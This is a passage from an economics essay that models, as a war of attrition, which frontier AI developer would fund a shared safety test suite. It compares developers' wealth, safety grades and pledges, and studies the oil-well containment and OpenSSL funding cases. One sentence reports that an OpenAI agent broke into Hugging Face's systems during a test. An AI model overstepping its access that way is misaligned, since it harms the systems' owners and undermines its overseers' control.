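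Now add a third developer, C, whose value may be anything up to $300 million. A pays at the start only if its value exceeds $300 million, which happens 67 percent of the time. Otherwise, A and C wait for each other, and B stays out of the war at first, whatever its value. A and C begin with a combined provision rate of 0.4 a year, and even a B with the highest possible value would keep waiting at any rate above 0.05. B has a chance of paying only after about seven years, and only one game in twelve lasts that long. When B joins, A and C reduce their rate by more than B adds, so the combined rate drops from 0.10 to 0.075 a year.

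At most one developer can have a positive probability of paying at the start, because if two did, each would wait for the other. At least two must also be active from the start, because a developer that was the only possible provider would gain nothing by waiting. The other developers may join later, one after another. Li notes that Kambe (2019) found a similar pattern in a model where players know each other's values but some may face an infinite cost.

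C's arrival makes A less likely to pay at once, but the average loss stays at 11 percent. Li proves that when all values within each range are equally likely, the loss depends only on the highest value any player could have. If C's highest possible value doubled to $600 million, A would pay at once only a third of the time, and the loss would still be 11 percent. If A's highest possible value doubled to $1.8 billion, the loss would halve. With other distributions, raising a less keen player's range can either shorten or lengthen the average delay.

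Li's model has essentially one equilibrium, which is unusual for a war of attrition and depends on the stubborn types. If one developer is a little too slow to pay for the suite, the others must speed up to keep it willing to wait. But the slow developer can't speed up without making the others want to wait, so it falls further behind. Only one path of play avoids this drift and has every developer that wants the suite eventually pay. Without stubborn types, if two developers are both certain to want the suite enough to pay for it, there is again a continuum of equilibria, including some in which one of them always pays immediately.

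### Why a developer pays sooner if others think it cares more

Li compares two developers who are in the same war and differ in only one respect. A developer with a lower cost pays sooner at any given value, because it loses more by delaying its net gain and saves less if another developer pays. A more impatient developer also pays sooner. For example, a developer that values the suite at $250 million is normally indifferent between paying and waiting when the others provide at a rate of 0.15 a year. That rate would be about 0.21 if its cost were $80 million instead of $100 million, or about 0.23 if only its discount rate changed, to 15 percent. In either case, the others would have to provide at a higher rate to make waiting worthwhile, so the developer would stop waiting earlier.

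What the developers believe about each other's values also matters. Suppose B's value is drawn from between zero and $300 million, with every amount equally likely, and A's is the larger of two such draws, so A is more likely to value the suite highly. If both in fact value it at $250 million, then under Li's equations A pays at the start, while B would wait about 20 months for A to pay.

The two developers have the same cost, patience and value, so only the beliefs about them can explain the difference. B waits because it thinks A will probably pay soon. A knows B is waiting, so A has less to gain by waiting too. In this example, A pays at the start whenever its value exceeds $227 million, while B would always wait at least a little.

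The comparison requires the two developers to have the same range of possible values. It depends on what Li calls the revelation rate, which measures how likely a developer's value is to be close to v once the others know that it is no higher than v. If two developers are equally likely to be stubborn but have different ranges, the one with the higher revelation rate still pays earlier at any given value, but the other starts paying first.

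A developer therefore has a reason to appear less interested in safety tools than it is. Merely saying so should not persuade rivals, but a pattern of behaviour that requires sacrifice or has lasted a long time might. Myatt likewise concludes that players have an incentive to appear stronger. The wrong developer may also end up paying. In Myatt's discussion of public goods, the player who looked most efficient beforehand provides the good fairly quickly, even if another would have been the better provider.

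### Large groups

The limit on delay in very large groups also holds when players differ. Li finds that if players have the same cost and discount rate but different ranges of possible values, the cost of delay approaches c/v, where v is the highest value any player could have.

This is because the others must provide at the rate h = r(v − c)/c, which leaves a player with this highest value indifferent between providing the good and waiting. In a large population, one player adds a negligible amount to this rate, so h is also the rate for the whole group. The share of the good's value lost to delay is r/(h + r) = c/v.

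If the suite costs $100 million and the highest possible value to a developer is $900 million, the group provides it at a rate of about 0.8 a year, waits 15 months on average and loses 11 percent. If no developer could value it above $150 million, the group would wait about 20 years and lose two-thirds. The number of less keen developers makes almost no difference, because they hold out so long that somebody else has almost certainly paid by then. All of this loss comes from waiting, since somebody in a very large group eventually pays.

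This suggests that the possibility of one very keen developer shortens the wait more than dozens of mildly interested ones do. Li illustrates this with a political example. In October 2011, attackers killed all 13 crew members of two Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong River, near the borders of Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. Drug trafficking in the area had long hurt those three countries but had not directly concerned China. Within months of the attack, China took the lead in setting up joint river patrols. In the model, the attack meant that China might value security more than any other country would, which makes China likely to provide it immediately. Li does not test other explanations for China's response.

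The table lists what each result needs and what it implies for A and B.

| Basis of the prediction | Main assumptions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | Known and steady payoffs, no end date | B, 94 percent of the time, after 14 months on average |
| Bilodeau and Slivinski | Known payoffs, a known end date, a one-time cost | A, at once |
| Myatt | Private values, a vanishing chance that a player never gives in | The one that others believe to be keener, almost at once |
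| Georgiadis and colleagues | Known but fluctuating payoffs, different payoffs from giving in, no randomising at a single level | Either A or B, without randomising |
| Li | Private values, known costs and discount rates, a real chance of stubborn types | A, at once, 83 percent of the time if all values in each range are equally likely; otherwise a long wait |

### Do the small exploit the great?

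In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson reached a similar conclusion without a waiting game. He argued that when the members of a small group differ in size, the smaller ones tend to exploit the larger. The member with the most to gain buys some of the good for its own benefit, which leaves the others little reason to add more.

Olson's argument is about how much each member contributes, while the war of attrition is about when somebody pays for the whole good. Both lead to the same conclusion if the smaller party would never pay alone. If B valued the suite at $80 million, less than it costs, A would gain nothing by waiting for B and would pay at once in every equilibrium.

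They can disagree when B would also be willing to buy the suite by itself. B paying immediately is then an equilibrium too, and in the mixed equilibrium the great exploit the small. Recovering Olson's result requires an additional assumption, such as a last date or a chance that a developer is stubborn. Even then, the "great" party is the one with the most to gain relative to its cost, which need not be the largest company. A very rich developer with little use for the suite is well placed to hold out.

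"Exploit" may also be too strong a word. When A pays, it could complain about covering the whole bill, but it still comes out $800 million ahead, compared with $150 million for B.

### Experiments with unequal players

In *Volunteering a Public Service* (2001, published in a journal in 2004), Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman tested whether people reason backward from a last date. Each group of three needed one volunteer, and everyone could wait for someone else to take on the cost. According to Hörisch and Kirchkamp, the players knew each other's costs, and the theory predicted that one of them would volunteer in the first round. But they waited substantially longer.

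This result seems to conflict with Hörisch and Kirchkamp's own experiment, where people gave up sooner than predicted. But when the prediction is no delay at all, any hesitation or confusion makes the average wait longer than predicted, because nobody can volunteer before the start. The result is therefore good evidence that people do not reliably carry out the backward reasoning, and weaker evidence that unequal players are especially eager to fight.

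Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that their participants did not see the theoretical solution as the obvious way to play. They propose that participants could not accurately predict what the others would do and chose whatever seemed best on average. This explanation generally fitted the data well.

There is also a simpler reason to expect A to pay before B. A will keep waiting only if it believes that B will provide at a rate of at least 0.8 a year, which means at least a 55 percent chance that B pays within the year. B needs only about a 5 percent chance that A does. If neither has a firm idea what the other will do, A is much more likely to decide that waiting isn't worthwhile. This argument doesn't require a last date or a chain of reasoning about what a rival will do in thirteen years, but it allows for some delay while A remains hopeful. The gap between the two thresholds also shrinks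 as the developers' valuations get closer.

A later experiment suggests some caution about this. *Asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* (Kawagoe, Takizawa and Yamamori, 2023) studied players with different costs of volunteering. In the basic volunteer's dilemma, each player decides once whether to volunteer, with no waiting, but the game has the same strange mixed equilibrium. With A's and B's values, B would volunteer 89 percent of the time and A only 33 percent.

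The sociologist Andreas Diekmann conjectured in 1993 that the player with the lower cost is more likely to volunteer if the group settles on the equilibrium that is less risky when players are unsure what the others will do. Kawagoe and colleagues found that this theory did not explain behaviour in every case. The best of the models they compared assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, more often when the options are close in value.

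## How the frontier developers differ and what waiting would look like

Which company will pay for a shared test suite depends on what the suite is worth to each developer, what it would cost each to build, how much each loses from delay and what each believes about the others. Companies publish very little of this information, but their accounts and public promises give enough indirect evidence for a rough guess about who would pay first.

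### Wealth

Anthropic's finances are public because it plans to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million but had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The $100 million suite in the earlier examples would cost about 13 hours of the quarter's revenue. The quarter's costs included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Some of that money may reach safety research through charities, and Anthropic would then be funding research without having chosen the project.

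As of June 2026, investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which holds a stake in the company, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, about $1 for every $4,000 of assets. In 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The foundation's figures come from *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), an article that an AI system wrote from public information, so they are less reliable than the figures for Anthropic. Most of the assets are shares and warrants in OpenAI, which the foundation can't hand out like cash.

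Google and Meta can pay from their advertising businesses, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. A lack of money is very unlikely to stop any of these companies from building a $100 million suite.

Wealth affects a developer's indifference rate only if it changes the value of the suite, its cost or the developer's patience. Great wealth may even delay funding. If a suite costs 13 hours of revenue, senior staff may never consider who should pay for it, and the resulting delay would look like strategic waiting although nobody had decided to wait.

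### What a developer stands to lose

A suite is valuable partly because it makes an accident less likely, and an accident at one company can hurt all of them. Customers can easily check which of two models writes better code, but serious safety failures are so rare that customers can't easily tell which model is safer. When they read about a failure at one company, they may trust AI in general less. Governments may also respond with rules for the whole industry.

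No developer publishes an estimate of this value that outsiders could use in the model, and small changes in the assumptions matter a lot. If a major accident anywhere in the industry would cut OpenAI's valuation by a fifth, and the suite would lower the chance of such an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, the suite would be worth about $170 million to OpenAI, more than it costs. If the accident would cut the valuation by only a tenth, the suite would be worth $85 million, and OpenAI would be a stubborn type.

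Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI, so a backlash could threaten their whole business, while Google and Meta would still have advertising. This probably makes executives at Anthropic and OpenAI more worried. But the model uses losses in dollars, and a very large company can lose more from a modest percentage fall in its value than a smaller company loses from a severe one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides evidence on how seriously each developer takes the danger. The institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One area, "existential safety", includes each company's strategy for extreme risks, its own technical safety research and its support for outside research.

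| Developer | Overall grade | Existential safety | Other large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | None |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | None |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | D+ | F | Advertising |
| Z.ai | D- | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | Online retail |
| xAI | F | F | Rockets, satellites |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None |
| Mistral | F | F | None |

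The grades cover practices rather than spending, so a company can do badly on them while paying for something useful. Still, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. These two companies look most like stubborn types. But xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, so its staff may have been doing work that the reviewers couldn't see.

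### Cost and impatience

A developer that already tests its own models has done much of the work on a shared suite of tests. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad set of evaluations, and praises Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme and whether they can do AI research autonomously. To share their tests, companies like these would mostly need to document them, maintain them and give up whatever advantage they provide.

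Computing power may cost a rich company more than a poorer one. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than power secured under multi-year deals. Safety experiments are therefore expensive for a company that is short of chips, even if it has plenty of cash. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which should eventually make such experiments cheaper.

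Delay also loses more value in AI than a 10 percent discount rate implies, because tests go out of date. Suppose new models would make a suite obsolete after two years on average, whether or not anybody had built it by then. This raises the effective discount rate from 10 to 60 percent a year. If the suite is still worth $300 million at the moment of payment, each developer's indifference rate rises from 0.2 to 1.2 a year. With two identical developers, the combined rate would be 2.4 a year, and the mean wait would fall from two and a half years to about five months. In about one case in six, the suite would become obsolete before anyone paid. If these numbers are roughly right, a war of attrition over a test suite should last months, and a delay of several years probably has another cause.

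### Who would pay first

Value, cost and impatience can each point to a different company. The three developers below are invented.

| Developer | Value of the suite | Cost | Discount rate | Indifference rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains the most | $400m | $100m | 10% | 0.3 |
| Can build it most cheaply | $250m | $50m | 10% | 0.4 |
| Is the most impatient | $200m | $100m | 50% | 0.5 |

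If the three developers held the same beliefs about one another, the impatient one would pay first, even though the suite is worth twice as much to the one that gains the most. Bilodeau and Slivinski's method of reasoning backward from a last date gives the same order.

Google could have the most to gain because of its size. OpenAI may have the lowest cost, given the tests it already runs. Anthropic may be the most impatient, since an accident just before a share sale would be especially expensive. These are guesses, because only the companies know their own benefits, costs and impatience.

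In Li's model, a developer also pays sooner if its rivals think it cares more than they do, even if it actually values the research no more than they do. Anthropic has done the most to create this belief. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. OpenAI has created similar expectations through its foundation, whose initial $25 billion commitment covers AI resilience and curing diseases, two of its first three programmes.

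Neither promise sets an amount for shared safety research. A company with a duty to balance several interests can still spend very little on any one of them, and the foundation could honour its $25 billion commitment mainly by funding medicine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thinks Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. According to Mowshowitz, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but it wants any other steps to slow AI development to apply across the industry.

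Other developers' safety pledges have become more conditional too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some had cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

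These retreats differ from moves in a war of attrition, where each company tries to look less willing to contribute so that a rival will do it instead. One developer's test suite can serve everybody, but one developer's pause leaves the danger from the others in place, so a company that says "we'll stop if you stop" wants its rivals to stop too. The retreats do suggest that these companies have become less willing to act alone, and rivals may conclude that they are also less willing to pay for test suites.

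Anthropic still seems the most likely first provider, with OpenAI a close second. Both depend on AI for their income, already have relevant tests and have said publicly that safety is part of their purpose. But these are also reasons to expect a private return. A company that sells itself as the responsible developer may publish safety tools to attract customers and staff, and would then pay early without any contest over who gives in.

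### Open-weight developers as free riders

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models and can use published safety research without paying for it. According to the Future of Life Institute, as of June 2026 the three Chinese companies had not published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But Z.ai had built some safety research into its products, and Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

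If Anthropic is certain that DeepSeek won't build a test suite, it gains nothing by waiting for DeepSeek to build one. American developers could object that they are subsidising competitors, but free riding by companies like DeepSeek delays payment only if the payer loses something when those companies use the results, for instance because a safer DeepSeek wins customers from it. A payer with that worry may keep its research private.

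If an accident would hurt the whole industry, the company that pays for safety research should want every developer to use it, especially those that do the least of their own. The greater danger may be that those developers don't bother to use it. Some of the research is also less useful to them. For example, a filter that a company runs on its own servers does little good once anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

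Open-weight developers also contribute models that researchers can download and study without asking for access. This contribution doesn't appear in a budget, but it lowers the cost of safety research for everybody. The downloaded models are usually somewhat behind the most capable ones.

### Why a developer might avoid learning its own cost

So far we have assumed that each developer knows what it would cost to provide the good. Morath shows that a party in a war of attrition may do better by not learning its cost, even if the information is free.

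Suppose a new kind of safety work will cost a developer either $20 million or $100 million, with equal probability. Two developers can each learn their own cost for free. Each can see whether the other has looked, but not what it found. Each month of waiting costs each of them $10 million, and if neither has paid after two months, a random draw decides which one must pay.

A developer that hasn't looked expects a cost of $60 million if it pays now. If it waits for the draw, it expects to lose at most $50 million, which is $30 million (half of $60 million) plus $20 million for the two months. It therefore won't pay early, and its rival knows this. A rival that has looked and found a cost of $20 million will pay immediately, because waiting for the draw would cost it $30 million on average. If the rival finds a cost of $100 million, both wait for the draw.

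On average, the ignorant developer loses $25 million and the informed one loses $45 million. Neither would do better by changing its choice, since each would have lost about $32 million if both had looked and $50 million if neither had. In equilibrium, either one looks and the other doesn't, or both randomise. If one developer has to decide first, it stays ignorant and the other looks.

Here, staying ignorant commits a developer to not paying too soon. The two developers together lose $70 million, compared with $64 million if both had looked. The advantage disappears if the deadline is distant. In this example, both developers do better by looking if the draw is more than about three and a half months away.

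This could explain why a company never asks anyone to price a shared project. It probably doesn't apply to ordinary test suites, because developers that test their own models already have a good idea of the cost, and their rivals know they do. It seems more relevant to unfamiliar work, such as giving outside researchers deep access to an unreleased model, but only if somebody is about to force a decision.

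### How to recognise a war of attrition

Outsiders have to infer waiting from when a public good became feasible, who paid for it, when they paid, and how much. Different explanations for a delay predict different combinations of these facts.

| What happens | Likeliest explanation | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| A long delay, then one party pays the full cost | War of attrition | The others wanted the good and could have paid |
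| Quick payments that fall well short of what the good needs | Ordinary free riding | Some parties give less when others give more |
| A quick payment of the full cost | Private return or a dominant provider | The payer profits by itself, or nobody else would have paid |
| A long delay after somebody has agreed to pay | Legal or administrative obstacles | Payment follows a hire, a contract or legal clearance |
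| No interest, then payment soon after an accident | A change in how much the good is worth | Parties that had ignored the problem begin to pay |

The delay should run from when the good became feasible and worth its cost to at least one party. Counting from the day a company announced its plans would leave out most of the waiting. A payment is "full" if it covers the cost of the good, however rich the payer is, so $10 million is full payment for a $10 million tool but a small part of the cost of a $500 million research programme.

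Ordinary free riding is possible only if parties can contribute in parts. Each may then give a little immediately, for appearances or because it values the first few projects, and leave the rest to others. Economists call it crowding out when one party's contribution causes another to give less, and it is good evidence that the parties treat each other's money as a substitute for their own. If a company gives more when its rivals do, they are probably following an agreement or matching each other. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a joint standards body, which would fit this second pattern if they share the cost.

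Quick payment in full is the hardest case to interpret. The war of attrition has equilibria in which one party pays at once, so speed alone doesn't refute it. If the payer would have built the good even when sure that a rival was about to, it had a private return. The rivals' later behavior is also evidence. Rivals that build their own version after a free one exists must be getting something from building it, whereas rivals that adopt the free one may have been hoping that someone else would build it.

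Administrative delay can look like strategic waiting. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending on technical safety, and that surprisingly few excellent projects were ready for money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A funder short of staff or projects wants to pay and isn't hoping that a rival will pay instead. Lawyers can also delay companies if they worry that an agreement between competitors breaks antitrust law. One sign that a delay is administrative is that funding starts once the obstacle is gone, even though nobody else has changed their behaviour.

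In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services in the US defend themselves against cyberattacks. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, reports that the company had faced more scrutiny since July, when one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The timing suggests that the accident gave OpenAI more reason to be seen to act. The help also includes OpenAI's own AI tools, which suggests a private return, since the programme may bring in customers. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires OpenAI to have been waiting for a rival to pay.

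## Oil-well containment and OpenSSL: two shared safety goods paid for after an accident

In two older cases, companies also paid soon after an accident, and enough time has passed to see the results. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, large oil companies bought equipment that can seal a leaking well on the deep seabed. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, technology companies began funding OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the internet relied on. It is doubtful that the companies in either case had been waiting for each other to pay, although both cases look like wars of attrition that an accident ended.

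### What the oil industry had in April 2010

On 20 April 2010, BP lost control of its Macondo well, about 5,000 feet below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and more than four million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It found that the industry had no proven way to stop such a leak quickly, apart from trying to close the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well. BP's plan for the area included only one remedy, drilling a second well to relieve the first, and that would take months.

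The Secretary of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) cites a congressional review of five major oil companies, which concluded that they were no better prepared for a major spill than BP. Engineers had to improvise at Macondo. They lowered a dome over the leak, but icy crystals formed inside it and made it float.

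Some useful equipment did exist. Helix Energy Solutions, an offshore service company, owned vessels that helped bring the well under control. Its chief executive told Congress that the company had worked on deepwater wells for more than 15 years (Kratz 2011, *Gulf of Mexico*). The industry also had a shared oil-cleanup organization, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which it had formed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. Claims Journal (2010) reported that much of the organization's available equipment was already in the Gulf. An earlier accident had thus led the companies to buy protection together, but only against oil already in the water.

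### Who paid for the containment system

Thirteen weeks after the blowout, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips committed $1 billion to a containment system. Most of the dates below come from the Interior Department's memorandum and *Marine Well Containment Company*, a presentation by the new company's chief executive (Massey, 2011).

| Date | Event | Weeks after the blowout |
|---|---|---|
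| 28 May 2010 | The Interior Department suspends deepwater drilling for six months | 5 |
| 22 June 2010 | A federal court blocks the suspension | 9 |
| 12 July 2010 | The department orders a new suspension, to last until 30 November | 12 |
| 15 July 2010 | A cap stops the leak | 12 |
| 21 July 2010 | Four oil companies pledge $1 billion | 13 |
| November 2010 | The regulator announces checks on every deepwater operator's access to containment equipment | About 30 |
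| 10 December 2010 | The Marine Well Containment Company comes into being | 33 |
| 17 February 2011 | An interim system is ready | 43 |
| 31 March 2011 | The period for founding members ends, with ten companies | 49 |

Each of the four companies contributed $250 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Major Oil Companies Join Together to Create "Marine Well Containment Company"* (2011), and Claims Journal reported that they would also cover any additional costs. In the founding announcement, ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico Planned* (2010), the companies promised a system that could start moving within 24 hours, work at a depth of 10,000 feet and capture 100,000 barrels of oil a day. In September, ExxonMobil announced that BP, as part of its plan to join, would provide its own containment equipment while the new system was being built.

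BP joined early in 2011. Apache, Anadarko, BHP Billiton, Statoil and Hess followed, according to *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"* (2011) by Massey, the chief executive of the Marine Well Containment Company. The ten members have equal shares and equal votes, and the company said that each would also share the development and operating costs. If they split a $1 billion bill equally, each founder would pay $100 million instead of $250 million, and Hess would pay as much as ExxonMobil. The five smaller companies' late arrival is weak evidence of free riding, because membership did not open until mid-February.

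The members had drilled about 70 percent of the Gulf's deepwater wells from 2007 to 2009. Any other operator can get access by paying a fee for each well it drills. The containment system is therefore a club good, which its owners can withhold from companies that don't pay. This removes most of the advantage of waiting for somebody else to build the system, since a company that waits still has to join or rent it.

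Many smaller companies chose a third option, the Helix Well Containment Group, which Helix and independent producers formed in December 2010. It had 23 members by April 2011 and relied partly on vessels that had worked at Macondo. Its first system could operate at 5,600 feet, compared with 8,000 feet for the larger companies' interim system. Kratz maintained that the group's system would have completely contained the Macondo leak. Members share experts and equipment in an emergency. Under an agreement that began in 2021, they paid Helix an annual fee and got credit against that fee whenever they hired Helix's main vessels, according to the industry magazine JPT.

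The second system gave smaller companies an alternative to paying an equal share of a billion-dollar project, though it would have been a waste if the first had been free to everyone. Both groups lasted well beyond the crisis. In 2025, the larger one ordered a containment system that a drill ship can deploy (Marine Well Containment Company's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project* (2025)).

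### How a shock can end a war of attrition

In the basic war of attrition, the cost of waiting a year stays constant. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, lets this cost change at random over time. Two players can both see the current conditions, and a change that raises the cost for one lowers it for the other. In a price war, for example, a firm that gains market share can afford to fight for longer, while its rival loses money faster.

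Under Gieczewski's assumptions, this game has only one equilibrium. Each player has a critical level of conditions at which it gives in. Between the two levels, both strictly prefer to keep fighting because each sees a good enough chance that changing conditions will soon make the other give in. Neither player randomises, so the outcome is uncertain only because nobody knows which critical level conditions will reach first.

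Suppose two oil companies each want a containment system that costs $1 billion, so the one that holds out longer saves $1 billion. Waiting initially costs each company $1 billion a year. Public and political pressure then shifts between them at random, and a typical shift over a year adds $1 billion to one company's annual cost and subtracts the same from the other's. Ignoring discounting, Gieczewski's equations imply that a company pays for the system once its cost of waiting reaches about $1.47 billion a year. The two companies are equally likely to reach that point first, and the wait lasts about 11 weeks on average. If costs stayed at $1 billion a year, the wait in the usual mixed equilibrium would average six months.

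Suppose an accident raises one company's cost of waiting to $3 billion a year. That is far above the level at which it gives in, so it pays immediately. This example does not fit the model exactly, because the model assumes that conditions change gradually and an accident changes them suddenly.

A more serious difficulty is that the blowout made waiting more expensive for every company that wanted to drill. If the accident permanently added $2 billion a year to both companies' costs, the gap between their critical levels would narrow, and the average wait would fall from 11 weeks to about four. Gieczewski also extends the model to conditions that can worsen for both players together as well as shift the balance between them. This version still has one equilibrium, and either player may give in first. If conditions can only improve or worsen for both together, as in the model by Georgiadis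 and colleagues, the players know in advance who will give in first, although this may depend on which equilibrium they are in.

The model also differs from the basic one in when it predicts a war will end. With steady costs, a war is most likely to end at the very beginning, but with changing costs it rarely does, because conditions need time to reach somebody's critical level. Testing this would take many similar cases, because a single pledge after 13 weeks is consistent with both models.

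Gieczewski's analysis of partial concessions fits the oil case less well. For a public good, a partial concession means paying some of the bill now and leaving the rest in dispute. If the prize is money, this never helps the player who does it, because it reduces that player's own reason to hold out as well as the rival's. Yet four oil companies each paid a quarter of the bill, because they had an agreement. Players in the model cannot make their payments conditional on each other's.

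### Were the oil companies waiting for each other?

Deepwater drilling began in earnest in the late 1990s, so the industry went without a containment system for more than ten years. An interim version was ready seven months after the four companies made their pledge, though its designers could use what engineers had learned at Macondo. A lack of technology seems unlikely to explain the whole delay.

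Strategic waiting is also a weak explanation for the lack of a containment system before the accident. The National Commission blamed a culture of complacency, in which high profits and the absence of major crises had given companies a false sense of security. If that is right, the companies thought the system was worth less than it cost. That would make them stubborn types, at least until the accident changed their minds, rather than keen buyers hoping a rival would pay first. The investigators' findings described here include no case of a company holding back in the hope that another would build the system.

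After the accident, the drilling suspension gave companies a much more direct reason to pay. The Interior Department's memorandum called it reasonable to require workable plans for containing a blowout before new deepwater drilling resumed. The pledge came nine days later, which is very little time to plan a billion-dollar system. The industry already had a task force on containment by 6 July, so the companies probably began work under the first suspension. The Maritime Executive described their announcement as part of an effort to get the ban lifted. The cap at Macondo had also stopped the leak six days before the pledge, which may have made the companies more confident that their system would work.

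The November notice then addressed the companies that had not paid. In the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Issues Guidance on Corporate Statement of Compliance*, the regulator confirmed that it would check whether each operator could deploy enough containment equipment to respond promptly to a blowout. The Helix group formed the following month and designed its plan to meet the notice's requirements. By April 2011, the regulator had granted six drilling permits based on the Helix system and several more based on the larger companies' system. Access to a system now brought a company a private return in the form of permission to drill.

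Regulation may also have caused some of the delay. Kratz complained that uncertainty about what the government would accept was a major obstacle to getting producers to commit resources. A company in that position is waiting for the regulator to decide, and would wait even if it had no rivals.

Reputation probably mattered too, since every oil company had reason to look responsible in the summer of 2010, but a company that wanted only that could have made a cheaper promise. The suspension better explains why the companies put money into containment and insisted that the system was good enough to get permits.

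### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free code library that servers and devices use to encrypt the data they send. On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read data from a server's memory, including passwords. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*. Its users therefore gave little voluntarily, though the figure excludes anything the developers earned from paid work.

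The Linux Foundation, an open-source software non-profit, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative 17 days after the disclosure (InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014)). Ars Technica reported that the first 13 donors were Google, Facebook, Amazon Web Services, Intel, Qualcomm, IBM, Dell, Cisco, Fujitsu, NetApp, Microsoft, VMware and Rackspace. Each pledged at least $100,000 a year for at least three years, which came to $3.9 million. By 29 May, Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce had joined and brought the total to $5.4 million.

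OpenSSL shared the first grants with OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers securely, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks synchronized. The initiative also paid for an independent security audit of OpenSSL (The Linux Foundation (2014)).

The largest companies were not clearly the first to contribute. Google and Microsoft were among the first 13 donors, but so was the much smaller Rackspace, while HP and Huawei joined five weeks later. Smaller companies did not rely on larger ones to pay more, since the organiser had asked every company for the same amount. Donors also got seats on the initiative's steering committee, eWeek reported, so their money bought some influence as well as goodwill.

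In a war of attrition, one of the companies should have paid much sooner. Suppose each of the 13 valued secure encryption at $50 million and could have paid the whole $3.9 million itself. In the symmetric model, with a discount rate of 10 percent, one of them would pay after about nine months on average, and there is only about a 2 percent chance that none would have paid within three years. The $50 million is a guess, but it seems low for companies whose businesses depended on secure connections.

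A simpler explanation is that nobody had asked the companies to pay. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, told eWeek that every company he called wanted to help, and told Ars Technica, "We should have done this three years ago to be honest." If the companies really would have paid three years earlier, the funding came late because nobody had noticed the problem and called them.

However, Zemlin called them just after Heartbleed, when refusing would have looked terrible and $100,000 a year was a cheap way to avoid that. The same companies might have ignored the call in 2011. Their prompt agreement shows that cost was not the obstacle in 2014, but not how much they were protecting their reputations and how much they were responding to a new understanding of the risk. Regulation seems to have played little part, since Zemlin only asked for donations and no company needed a permit to keep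 using OpenSSL.

The Core Infrastructure Initiative continued after the initial attention faded. By June 2015 it had more than 20 founding companies and had hired a security expert to oversee its work. That month it announced nearly $500,000 for three more projects (The Linux Foundation, *Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative Funds Three New Projects*, 2015). In 2020 the Linux Foundation folded it into a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation.

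Some important projects were still short of money after the pool was set up. Werner Koch, who ran the encryption project GNU Privacy Guard, was going broke when the initiative gave him $60,000. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* reports that within weeks he had raised more than $100,000 elsewhere, with Facebook and the payments company Stripe among his supporters. The grant evidently didn't crowd out other donations. But the donors had again responded to one project in visible trouble, and the foundation wrote that many others were in a similar position.

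### What does not carry over to AI

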